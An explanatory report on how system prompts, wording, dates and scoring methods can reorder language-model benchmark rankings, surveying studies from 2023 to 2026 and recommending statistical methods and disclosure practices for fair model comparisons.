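Changing the prompt reverses the ranking of two models only if it helps the lower-scoring model more than the other, by more than the gap between their scores. Experimental results differ on how often this happens. Many of the striking reversals involve models with nearly equal scores or a scoring program that misreads answers, but some remain after closer inspection.

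### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it set the model's 90.0% on MMLU against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. The two models had not taken the test in the same way. GPT-4 saw five worked examples and answered directly. Gemini Ultra wrote out its reasoning 32 times for each question, and Google counted the majority answer if enough of the attempts agreed, or else the answer the model gave without random sampling. Critics called the comparison unfair. Google's own technical report on Gemini had the figures needed to check it:

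| Procedure | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples, direct answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 reasoned attempts per question | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points in the first row, and Gemini Ultra leads by 2.7 in the second. MMLU is large enough that each score has a standard error of only 0.3 points, so neither lead is likely to be due to chance. The ranking therefore depended on the procedure, even though both models were tested with the same procedure in each row. The announcement compared Gemini Ultra's score from the second row with GPT-4's from the first, which increased Gemini's lead to 3.6 points. Later that month, Microsoft researchers reported 90.1% for GPT-4 using their own elaborate prompting scheme, which put the two models level.

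One of the two procedures uses 32 times as many attempts as the other, so they differ in much more than wording. The dispute is therefore better evidence about elicitation in general than about system prompts.

### The Stanford comparison of prompting methods

Aali and colleagues, at Stanford, kept the number of attempts the same and varied the prompt. They used HELM, a Stanford framework whose public leaderboard usually runs every model under one fixed prompt. They tested six models on seven benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, GSM8K and four medical tests. They compared five prompting methods:

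- **The HELM baseline** asks for an answer without any reasoning.
- **Zero-Shot Predict** keeps the baseline's instruction but uses the layout of DSPy, a program for building prompts.
- **Zero-Shot CoT** adds a request for step-by-step reasoning.
- **Random search** also adds worked examples that an automatic search has selected.
- **MIPROv2** searches over both examples and instructions.

None of these assigns a role, and the study did not compare system prompts with user messages. The table gives each model's average over the seven benchmarks.

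| Model | HELM baseline | Zero-Shot CoT | Best method | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.2% | 2.3 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% | 5.0 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 4.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% | 4.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% | 7.0 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.4% | 12.6 points |

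The average gain is 6 points, and o3 Mini, the only reasoning model, gained the least. Although the gains are unequal, the six models rank in the same order on this average under all five methods.

The reordering happens within individual benchmarks. When each model gets its best method, the ranking changes on five of the seven, and first place changes on two. Aali and colleagues highlight three reversals, shown here with their 95% intervals:

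| Benchmark | HELM baseline | Each model's best method |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemini 2.0 Flash 84.0% (±2.3), GPT-4o 81.1% (±2.4) | GPT-4o 90.7% (±1.9), Gemini 2.0 Flash 84.2% (±2.3) |
| MMLU-Pro | o3 Mini 77.1% (±3.1), Claude 3.7 Sonnet 76.3% (±2.7) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 80.6% (±2.4), o3 Mini 78.4% (±3.1) |
| MedCalc-Bench (calculations from patient notes) | o3 Mini 34.0% (±2.9), Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.0% (±2.5) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 35.3% (±3.0), o3 Mini 34.7% (±3.0) |

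In none of the three reversals are the two models' intervals separate both before and after the prompt change. On GSM8K, GPT-4o's final lead is clear but Gemini's initial lead is not. On MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini's initial lead is clear, but Claude's final lead is well within the noise. On MMLU-Pro, both leads could be chance. Requiring separate intervals is a strict standard, because all the models answered the same questions and a difference can be real even when the intervals overlap. Still, the study did not prove these three reversals.

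The study did show that a prompt's effect depends on the model, which is easier to establish than a change in ranking. GPT-4o gained 9.6 points on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 0.2. Even if all four scores had come from separate sets of 1,000 questions, the difference between those gains would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a difference of 9.4 points is far too large to be chance. On MedCalc-Bench, Claude closed a 13-point gap.

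The researchers also picked each model's best method using the same scores they then compared, which favours lucky results. The bias is probably less than one percentage point, since there were only five methods and the automatic searches never saw the test questions. The reversals don't depend on this selection. When every model uses Zero-Shot CoT, GPT-4o leads Gemini on GSM8K by 90.7% to 83.1%, and Claude leads o3 Mini on MMLU-Pro by 79.7% to 76.2%.

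Most of the effect comes from asking for reasoning. Across all models and benchmarks, accuracy was 60.5% with the baseline, 61.4% with the new layout, 66.2% with step-by-step reasoning and 66.3% after automatic search. The baseline therefore favoured o3 Mini, which reasons without being asked. The six models date from 2024 and 2025. The leading models now all have built-in reasoning, so asking for it should change their ranking less.

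Layout can matter even for a reasoning model. On GPQA, o3 Mini rose from 57.6% to 66.6% when the same instruction was put in DSPy's layout, and Llama 3.3 70B rose from 40.4% to 55.8%. A likely cause is that the scorer could not read some answers under the baseline.

On MMLU-Pro, switching from the baseline to MIPROv2 reversed the ranking of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B, with well-separated intervals. Llama, which is about 18 times as large, led by 64.7% to 44.9% with the baseline but trailed by 56.5% to 68.6% with MIPROv2. Random search raised Llama's score to 68.5%. MIPROv2 had only 35 validation questions for this benchmark, so it may have picked a bad prompt for Llama. An evaluator who used MIPROv2 for every model would have reported a 12-point lead for Qwen, although the two models' best scores are practically equal.

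### Choosing prompts to win a leaderboard

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, asked how much someone could deliberately change a ranking. They studied embedding models, which search engines use to find relevant documents. These models turn each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Many accept a short instruction describing the task, and the main public leaderboard, MTEB, runs each model with a single instruction per task.

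One study tested six small models on 11 datasets, with about 40 instructions for each dataset. It ranked the models by total points, awarded for each model's place on each dataset. When one model gets its best instructions and the others keep their defaults, the ranks move by a few places; bge-large, for example, rises from fifth to third. When one model gets its best instructions and the others get their worst, any of the six can come first, including bge-small, which is last by default.

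That second result is an upper bound on the effect of manipulation. On the public leaderboard, each developer chooses the instruction only for their own model, so nobody can assign bad ones to competitors. A company could do so in its own report, where it runs every model, but it would have to search for the worst instruction for each rival. Careless prompting would rarely arrive at those instructions by chance.

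Comparing one model's score on its best prompt with another's on its worst can also make equally good models look different. If each model's score varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score from 40 prompts will be about 2.2 points above the mean and the worst about 2.2 below, so the favoured model will appear to lead by more than 4 points.

The milder scenario is closer to normal practice, and the study has some evidence that it happens. Most of the models had published scores above the median for their own 40 or so instructions. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that this doesn't require cheating, since a developer may just report the prompt that worked best during development. But the BGE models' default prompts did unusually badly on three tasks, with published scores near the bottom of their ranges.

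Embedding models don't write answers or follow conversations, and they have no system prompt in the usual sense. These six also have at most 0.6 billion parameters each. The sizes of the shifts therefore don't apply to chat models, but the incentive to report a favourable prompt does.

### Dates, typos and rewordings

Some prompt changes, such as a different date, should not affect a model's ability. Chat templates and company servers often insert today's date into the system prompt without telling the user. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models with every date in 2024, changing nothing else in the prompt.

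Changing the date in the prompt from 26 to 27 June reordered the top five models on MMLU. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss model replaced Qwen3-Next in first place, and Llama 3.1 70B rose from fifth to third. On average, a model's scores on its best and worst dates differed by 2.3 points on MMLU, 3.8 on GPQA and 7.75 on GSM8K.

Those are the extremes of a whole year, so they overstate the usual effect. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the standard deviation across dates was 0.78% of the score, or about half a percentage point. A shift of that size can reorder only models that were almost tied. Six different wordings of the system instruction produced the same variation, which suggests that the model's score varies with any change to its system prompt, not just a change of date.

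No date raised scores across models in general. A given date moved two models' scores in the same direction 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. In the four-part breakdown of a score, the prompt effect β(p) is close to zero, and nearly all of the date's effect is in the interaction γ(m, p). No date is therefore fair to every model. An evaluator who tests one model on Monday and another on Tuesday may unknowingly give them different system prompts. GPT-5.1's GPQA score varied by up to 4 points when it was tested over one week with reasoning off.

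Changes to the question text can reorder models too. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, extra spaces, stray quotation marks and paraphrases to standard benchmarks. In 63% of cases, a single kind of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families.

That figure counts every change of order, however small. If two adjacent models out of six swap places, Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is still 0.94. When the prompt contained no worked examples, splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, equivalent to one or two such swaps. Padding the prompt with quotation marks or line breaks changed the order more, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once, so some of the swaps may be ordinary variation between runs.

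The study left commercial models out of the ranking test but measured how much their scores fell. The worst paraphrase lowered GPT-5's average score across six multiple-choice benchmarks by 5.7 points, and Claude Opus 4.5's by only 0.4. A comparison that used that wording would have shifted the gap between them by about five points in Claude's favour. But GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, and its score might have fallen less at its normal setting.

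Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, explain why a larger benchmark may not cure this. They argue that evaluators should state what they mean by capability before they measure it. In one of their models, the score on question i is

θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + εᵢ,

where θᵢ is the model's underlying performance on the question, s(xᵢ) is the effect of its wording, r(h) the effect of settings such as temperature, g(c) the effect of context such as the system prompt, and εᵢ random error. Adding questions averages out the random error but not g(c), just as it leaves the interaction under a fixed prompt unchanged. The wording effects may not cancel either, since the same few people usually write all the questions in a similar style.

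Jo and Wilson tested seven small models (1 to 7 billion parameters) on eight tasks, using 20 rewordings of each question. On a task about judging what caused an event, a smaller Qwen model beat the 7-billion-parameter one under the original wording, and a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model beat the 4-billion-parameter version. Averaging over the rewordings put the larger model ahead in both pairs. This is consistent with the original wording having been misleading, but the task has only 146 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points. The researchers also shuffled the answer options in questions that had them, so wording wasn't the only change.

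### How much comes from rigid scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity to prompts in earlier studies came from scoring programs that reject correct answers in an unexpected form. If a prompt leads some models to answer in such a form more often than others, it can change their ranking even though their knowledge is unchanged.

The researchers wrote 12 prompt templates for each benchmark and scored the results in two ways. For multiple-choice tests, the rigid method compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. In the other method, Gemini 2.0 Flash read the model's written response and decided whether it matched the correct answer. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between model rankings under different templates.

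| Benchmark | Rigid scoring, four open models | Model as judge, same four | Model as judge, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates under rigid scoring. When a judge scored the answers instead, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. This is very strong evidence that the wide range did not reflect differences in what the model knows.

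The GPQA Diamond results are less convincing. The correlation of 0.90 includes three commercial models, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Adding models that are clearly stronger than the rest raises the correlation, because they stay on top under any prompt. For the four open models alone it is 0.50, though with so few models, a single swap between neighbours lowers a perfect correlation to 0.80. Human markers also checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 GPQA Diamond questions. It was consistently right or consistently wrong under all 12 templates on only 52% of the questions, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge. Hua and colleagues take such results as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness, which seems too strong a conclusion for GPQA Diamond, the harder test. The changes between right and wrong answers largely cancelled out in the total score, but they could still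 decide the order of models with similar scores.

On the multiple-choice tests, the model wrote a response only when a judge scored it, so letting the model write may account for some of the added stability. The MATH benchmark avoids this problem because the model wrote its answer under both scoring methods. Its rule-based scorer could recognise equivalent mathematical expressions, and the correlation was 0.96 with either method, so a careful rule-based scorer can evidently do as well as a judge.

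Scoring can't explain all prompt sensitivity. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, tests a model's code by running it, so the layout of the answer matters little. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment, changing the date in the prompt still changed HumanEval results. Scores with the best and worst dates differed by an average of 4.8 points, or about 8 of the benchmark's 164 problems.

When a model judges other models' answers, the wording of the judge's prompt can also change the rankings. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), five rewordings of the prompt produced very different rankings of four models on SQuAD v2, a reading test, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.18. GPT-4o ranked from first to third, and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth. The order never changed on MT-Bench, which has open-ended conversations. Each test used only 100 samples, so small differences between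 models could account for some of the movement on SQuAD v2.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found much more agreement among rankings. Six models were ranked by how often they gave harmful answers, using twelve different judge prompts. The rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.89, and most reversals were among the models in the middle. The tested models' answers stayed fixed, so the judge alone caused the changes. Replacing the whole scoring method can change rankings more. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), which scored how faithfully models' written reasoning reflects what influenced their answers, Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 models under one scorer and seventh under another.

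### Stable groups and unstable middles

Rankings change less with the prompt when the models differ widely in ability. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models on summarising 850 EU legal documents with three prompts. The first was generic, the second added a role and some domain context, and the third asked for a summary in four specified sections. The overall score, from 0 to 1, averaged three measures of quality.

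The average overall score rose from 0.673 with the generic prompt to 0.681 with the role and context, and 0.694 with the specified sections. These effects are small next to the differences between models. The median model's score varied by 0.034 across prompts, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. (The paper gives the generic prompt as "Translate the following text", but models could hardly have summarised so well on that instruction, so it is probably a misprint.)

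The average Kendall correlation between the three rankings was 0.683, which means that about 17 of the 105 possible pairs among the 15 models changed order from one prompt to another. Some models moved by up to 7 places, although the top and bottom groups stayed separate. In the middle, a score change of 0.01 or 0.02 was enough to move a model several places. A buyer could therefore use the benchmark to tell good models from poor ones, but not to tell which of two mid-table models is better.

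Stability also depended on the measure. On BERTScore, which compares the summary's language with a reference summary, models moved by up to 10 places and the correlation was 0.505. Averaging three measures reduced some of this movement. The result covers only one task, and the models range from 1 to 70 billion parameters, so the strongest and weakest were likely to keep their positions. Rankings of five similar models would probably be less stable, like those in the middle of this table.

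*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) also found, using 100 prompt variants, that the comparison between models depended more on the subject of the questions than on the wording of the prompt. Someone choosing a model for legal work would do better to look at its law score than to worry about how the benchmark phrased its instructions.

### Tests on models from 2026

The rankings of recent models can shift between runs even when nothing about the test changes. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work in business software, ran 16 systems three times and found Spearman correlations of 0.92, 0.87 and 0.93 between runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first every time and Claude Opus 5 came second, once tied with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 moved from joint fifth to joint second and then to third. On this test, a correlation of about 0.9 between the rankings under two prompts would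 therefore not be evidence that the prompt had an effect.

In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) varied the prompt on recent chat models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They measured social bias by how often a model endorsed stereotypes, so their results are not direct evidence about capability, but they also compared rewording a question with repeating it. Three wordings of the same question changed a model's choice on 10.5% of statements, while asking three times in identical words changed it on 6.3%. More than half of the apparent sensitivity to wording was therefore ordinary variation between runs.

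Bias scores for each of the eight models varied by 5 to 14 points across five wordings, but the ranking mostly stayed the same. Four of the wordings produced rankings with Kendall correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 with the combined ranking. The fifth had a correlation of 0.71, which means it reversed the order of 4 of the 28 model pairs. Most of the changes were again in the middle of the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from third to sixth, while gpt-oss-20b had the lowest bias score under every wording.

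Changing the format of the task affected model rankings more than rewording it did. Gan and colleagues put the same 200 statements into four formats, such as a direct question about agreement or a choice between two sentences. Nine of the 28 model pairs reversed order at least once. For five of them, the 95% intervals for the difference between the two models were on opposite sides of zero in different formats, so those reversals are very unlikely to be noise. This is stronger evidence than the Stanford study has for its three highlighted reversals, but the formats set different tasks and may measure somewhat different things.

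The researchers also estimated how often relying on a single prompt puts models in the wrong order. As a reference, they averaged each model's score over 360 templates that varied the task, role, perspective and tone. They then simulated smaller tests with 200 responses per model. A test that used one template for all 200 responses ordered 20.6% of pairs of models differently from the reference. When they spread the 200 responses at random over all the templates and statements, the figure fell to 4.8%.

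None of these experiments ranks the current leading models on a capability test under several system prompts. The closest evidence comes from older models, and it could overstate or understate how much prompts reorder current ones. Built-in reasoning should remove the largest cause of reordering in the Stanford study. But the leading models also have closer scores, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that a benchmark may reliably rank models from a broad historical range yet fail to separate those at the frontier. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, the top two systems are 2.2 points apart on average, so a prompt that helped the second by three points more than the first would change the leader.

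## How to design and report a fair comparison

A prompt can suit one model better than another, so anyone comparing models has to decide where the prompts will come from. They can use one fixed prompt, a shared set of prompts, a separate prompt found for each model, or a prompt supplied by each developer.

The table lists how many answers each design needs for ten models and 500 test questions, with one attempt per question. The shared set has 20 prompts. The search involves testing 20 prompts per model on 150 separate tuning questions, then running each model's best prompt and a shared baseline prompt on the test questions.

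| Design | Question it answers | Answers needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | Which model does best under these exact instructions? | 5,000 | The order may change under another wording |
| Shared set, with mean and spread | Which model does best when nobody has adapted the prompt to it? | 100,000 | The result depends on which prompts are in the set |
| Per-model prompts, equal search | Which model does best after a given amount of effort? | 40,000 | Effort is hard to equalise |
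| Developers' own prompts | Which model does best when used as its developer advises? | 5,000, or 10,000 with a baseline | It partly measures the developer's skill at writing prompts |

All four are open to manipulation. With a fixed prompt, the evaluator can choose the wording after seeing the scores. If the prompt is public, a developer can also train its model on questions in that format to raise its score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models trained on a benchmark's contents or format may score higher than they would on unseen material.

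When models share a set of system prompts, whoever writes the prompts can skew the comparison. Suppose model A leads by 4 points under terse prompts and model B leads by 4 under detailed ones. With ten prompts of each kind, the models tie. With fifteen terse prompts and five detailed ones, A leads by 2, and the evaluator can still truthfully report averaging over 20 prompts. Skewing the results would be harder if the evaluator took an equal number of prompts from each developer or published the rule for writing them before the test.

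A company can report that it searched equally hard for good prompts for its own model and a competitor's, but leave out the months its staff had already worked on learning to prompt their own. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, describe similar temptations for commercial developers, such as comparing a system with others only when the comparison is favourable. They propose that evaluators register their plan in advance, as most countries require for clinical trials, and document and justify any departure from it. Registration would not reveal unrecorded work done before the plan, so evaluators should also have to estimate how much of that work they did.

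Developers who supply their own prompts can include formulas or hints, or tune the wording on the benchmark's public questions. They can also tell the model to solve every problem five times and compare the results, which raises the score by using more tokens. The organiser can counter this by banning subject matter from the prompts, setting the same token limit for everyone and testing on unpublished questions. The organiser also needs a prompt for any model whose developer doesn't supply one.

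The best design for a published capability ranking is usually to search for a system prompt separately for each model and report the resulting scores next to scores under a shared baseline prompt.

### Mean, best, worst or percentile

An evaluator who has run many prompts has to reduce the scores to one or two numbers, and the choice can decide which model wins. Suppose two models each have 20 scores that follow a normal distribution. Model A averages 74% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and model B averages 72% with a standard deviation of 5. The typical results would be:

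| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 | 76% | 81% |
| 90th percentile | 75% | 78% |
| Mean | 74% | 72% |
| 10th percentile | 73% | 66% |
| Worst of 20 | 72% | 63% |

The mean score across system prompts suits someone who will write an ordinary prompt and leave it alone. The best score suits someone who will search for a better one, although it needs confirming on new questions. The worst score matters to a company whose customers write their own instructions, but a single faulty prompt can determine it, such as one that leads the model to answer in a form the scoring program can't read.

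The best and worst scores also depend on how many prompts the evaluator tried. With 100 prompts instead of 20, model B's best score would typically be about 85%. A percentile doesn't tend to rise or fall as the number of prompts grows, so it is the better choice when two studies used different numbers of prompts. An evaluator who publishes any of these figures should also report the mean and standard deviation, which show whether a high score is typical of the model.

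The measured spread is larger than the real one because each score contains some chance error. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and chance alone would produce 2.0, the real spread is √(2.5² − 2.0²) = 1.5 points.

### A statistical model with a term for the prompt

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) provides a general method for separating the influences on a score. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy must account for chance in which questions the benchmark contains.

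Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a form of regression that can handle right-or-wrong results and treats the difficulty of each question as a random draw. It also separates differences in difficulty between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but found some questions much harder than others. When the models judged whether logical statements were valid, they were less consistent on each question, and difficulty varied less between questions.

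The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates advanced models, uses a simpler formula. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, CAISI (2026) gave each model m an ability θ and each question i a difficulty δ, and set

P(correct) = σ(θₘ − δᵢ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving.

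This formula has no term for the prompt, and NIST's summary of AI 800-3 describes none either. Adding one is therefore an extension of NIST's method:

P(correct) = σ(θₘ − δᵢ + βₚ + γₘₚ).

Here βₚ is the effect of prompt p on all models, and γₘₚ is the prompt-model interaction. An evaluator fits the formula to the results for every model, question and prompt. Treating the interaction terms as random draws pulls the poorly measured ones towards zero, so the evaluator is less likely to mistake noise for a prompt that suits one model. Running each prompt several times also helps, because answers can change even when the prompt doesn't.

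The most useful result is the standard deviation of the interaction. Call it τ, converted to percentage points. If the evaluator averages over P prompts, the interaction gives the gap between two models a standard error of

√(2τ²/P).

With τ at 2 points, the error is 2.8 points for one prompt and 0.6 points for 20, however many questions the benchmark has.

The formula assumes that the prompts are a random sample of those people might use, so it probably understates the error for twenty prompts written by one team in an afternoon. Whether a prompt appears to affect two models differently also depends on the scale. For example, a prompt that raises the odds of success by half takes one model from 50% to 60% and another from 90% to 93%. The formula contains no interaction in this case, although the gap between the models shrinks by 7 points. Evaluators should therefore report the scores in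 percentages alongside the fitted terms.

### Cutting 300,000 runs

A complete test of 10 models under 20 prompts, on 500 questions with 3 trials each, takes

10 × 20 × 500 × 3 = 300,000 runs.

At one cent per answer, this costs $3,000. For long agent tasks at $10 each, it would cost $3 million.

An evaluator can reduce the number of runs by sampling the questions. For each of the 20 prompts, the evaluator draws 50 of the 500 questions at random and puts them to all ten models once, which takes 10 × 20 × 50 = 10,000 runs. Fifty questions are far too few to score a single prompt, but each model still gives 1,000 answers across all 20 prompts.

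Another option is to keep all 500 questions but run each one once under each of five prompts, drawn at random from the 20. This takes 10 × 5 × 500 = 25,000 runs. To measure ordinary variation between runs, the evaluator can give 100 of the questions two extra trials under one prompt, which adds 2,000 runs.

The table compares the standard error of the gap between two models. It assumes that τ is 2 points and that the models get different results on 20% of questions.

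| Test | Runs | Error from prompts | Error from questions and trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 300,000 | 0.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 20 prompts, 50 questions each | 10,000 | 0.6 points | 1.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 5 prompts, 500 questions each | 25,000 | 1.3 points | 0.9 points | 1.5 points |

Sampling the questions gives the same precision as using five prompts, with fewer than half the runs. The complete test takes 30 times as many runs as sampling and only halves the error. If the claim covers questions outside the benchmark, the error would fall by less than half, because the calculation treats all answers as independent but the complete test asks each model the same 500 questions 60 times.

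Sampling leaves most combinations of prompt and question untested, but a statistical model can fill them in. PromptEval, which Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024), does this for one model at a time:

1. Run the model on a small sample of prompt-question pairs.
2. Fit a formula with a term for each prompt and each question. The prompt's term can draw on features of its wording.
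3. Use the formula to predict the chance of a correct answer for every untested pair.
4. Average the real and predicted results for each prompt, which gives an estimated score for every prompt and so the whole distribution.

On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated performance percentiles across 100 prompts with 2% of the runs needed to test every prompt in full. The models tested are now old, and the reduction in runs may be different for current ones. The method also gives little information about which prompt is worst, because it uses so few answers under each. To compare models, an evaluator can apply PromptEval to each one and compare the distributions.

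*ReliableEval*, by Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), addresses how many rewordings an evaluator has to sample to estimate the mean and spread reliably. In practice, an evaluator can start with five prompts and add more until the error in the measured gap is smaller than the difference they care about. They should decide on that difference in advance.

### What evaluators do now

CAISI combines two of the designs. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, and later for GLM-5.2, another open-weight Chinese model, it used the developer's recommended system prompt and settings. In agent tests, it gave every model the same software and the same token budgets. It first reproduced some of each developer's published scores to rule out configuration errors.

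CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives results for three mathematics tests run with a prompt from Z.ai, the model's developer. The prompt asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, scores were 5% to 10% lower. GLM-5.2 came second of five models on one test, with 97.8%, and third on another, with 98.6%. A 5% reduction in its score would have put it last on both.

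The other models probably did not get this prompt, because the scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match those CAISI published in May, before GLM-5.2's release. The comparison is a reasonable test of models used as their developers recommend, but it doesn't show whether the others would also have gained from a better prompt. They could not have gained much, since all of them scored at least 95%. Outsiders could notice the problem only because CAISI published the prompt's full text and its approximate effect. CAISI did not say whether the text went in the system prompt or the user's message.

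CAISI warns that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in system prompts, agent software and token budgets. Readers therefore can't safely compare CAISI's score for one model with another evaluator's score for a different model.

In its methodology published in 2025, Artificial Analysis committed to testing all models under identical conditions, with consistent prompts and no worked examples.

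For a test of writing software exploits, Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* (2026) lists the agent software (Claude Code version 2.1.207), reasoning effort, temperature and token limit. These details are more useful than a score alone, but the version number does not fully identify the system prompt, because Claude Code sends different prompts to different models.

The same card shows how an equal time limit can favour the faster model. On a set of 869 tasks, Z.ai set limits of two and six hours and calculated elapsed time from each model's typical speed, which was 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for its competitor Kimi K3. In two hours of continuous writing, GLM-5.3 would produce about 828,000 tokens and Kimi K3 about 288,000. The limit is reasonable for comparing how well the models serve a user who is waiting for an answer, but it is a poor basis for claiming that one model is more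 capable.

Carro, Burnell and colleagues also find that the largest developers' system cards give very little information about why the developer chose the reported benchmarks, or whether it ran others and left them out. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro suggest that the choice of benchmarks matters. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. On the benchmarks CAISI had committed to in advance, it was about eight months behind. CAISI had reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, so the choice of benchmarks is a more likely explanation for the gap than the prompt.

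### The status of NIST AI 800-2

NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's guidance on automated benchmark tests, still appears to be a draft. NIST published it in January 2026, took comments until 31 March, and had not listed a final version among its updates by early December. CAISI has changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its current role.

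NIST's draft advice on reporting is sensible but general. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* that NIST asks evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. NIST also suggests publishing results for individual questions, and treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It acknowledges that a statistical analysis may leave out the effect of prompt format.

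Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that sensitivity to wording is more widespread than the draft suggests. The researchers had tested agents built on 14 models, running each task five times, and found that the agents often handled technical failures such as timeouts but had trouble with trivial changes to the wording of the instructions. They want evaluators to report how much scores change under rewording, which would be a worthwhile addition to the confidence intervals.

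### What to disclose

Someone who wants to check a comparison needs the following from the evaluator:

- The exact text of every prompt behind a published score, including the system prompt, the chat template and the role under which the evaluator sent each message. If the software inserts a date or other default text, that belongs here too.
- The search budget for each model, in prompts tried, runs, money and staff time, with an estimate of any earlier work on that model.
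- The discarded prompts and their tuning scores.
- The division of the questions into tuning and evaluation sets, and how the evaluator made it.
- The scoring code, and the judge's prompt if a model marked the answers.
- Every model's score under a shared baseline prompt, with its uncertainty, next to the score under its own prompt.

The evaluator should also record the exact model version, the provider, the reasoning setting and the token limit. The Network recommends keeping full logs and labelling each run as debugging, development or final, so that nobody mistakes a trial run for a result. Publishing all the logs would ruin a benchmark whose questions are secret, so the evaluator can instead publish the prompts with the questions removed and let an independent auditor read the rest.

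The baseline scores are cheap to produce and change how a reader interprets the result. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on each of two models and reports these scores on 500 new questions:

| Model | Shared baseline prompt | Best prompt found for the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 74% | 76% |
| B | 66% | 77% |

A reader who saw only the last column would conclude that the models are about equally capable, which is a fair reading of a one-point difference. The baseline column shows that model B needed the prompt search to reach that score. A company that plans to write only one prompt should choose A, but one willing to spend a week on prompts could reasonably choose whichever model is cheaper to run.
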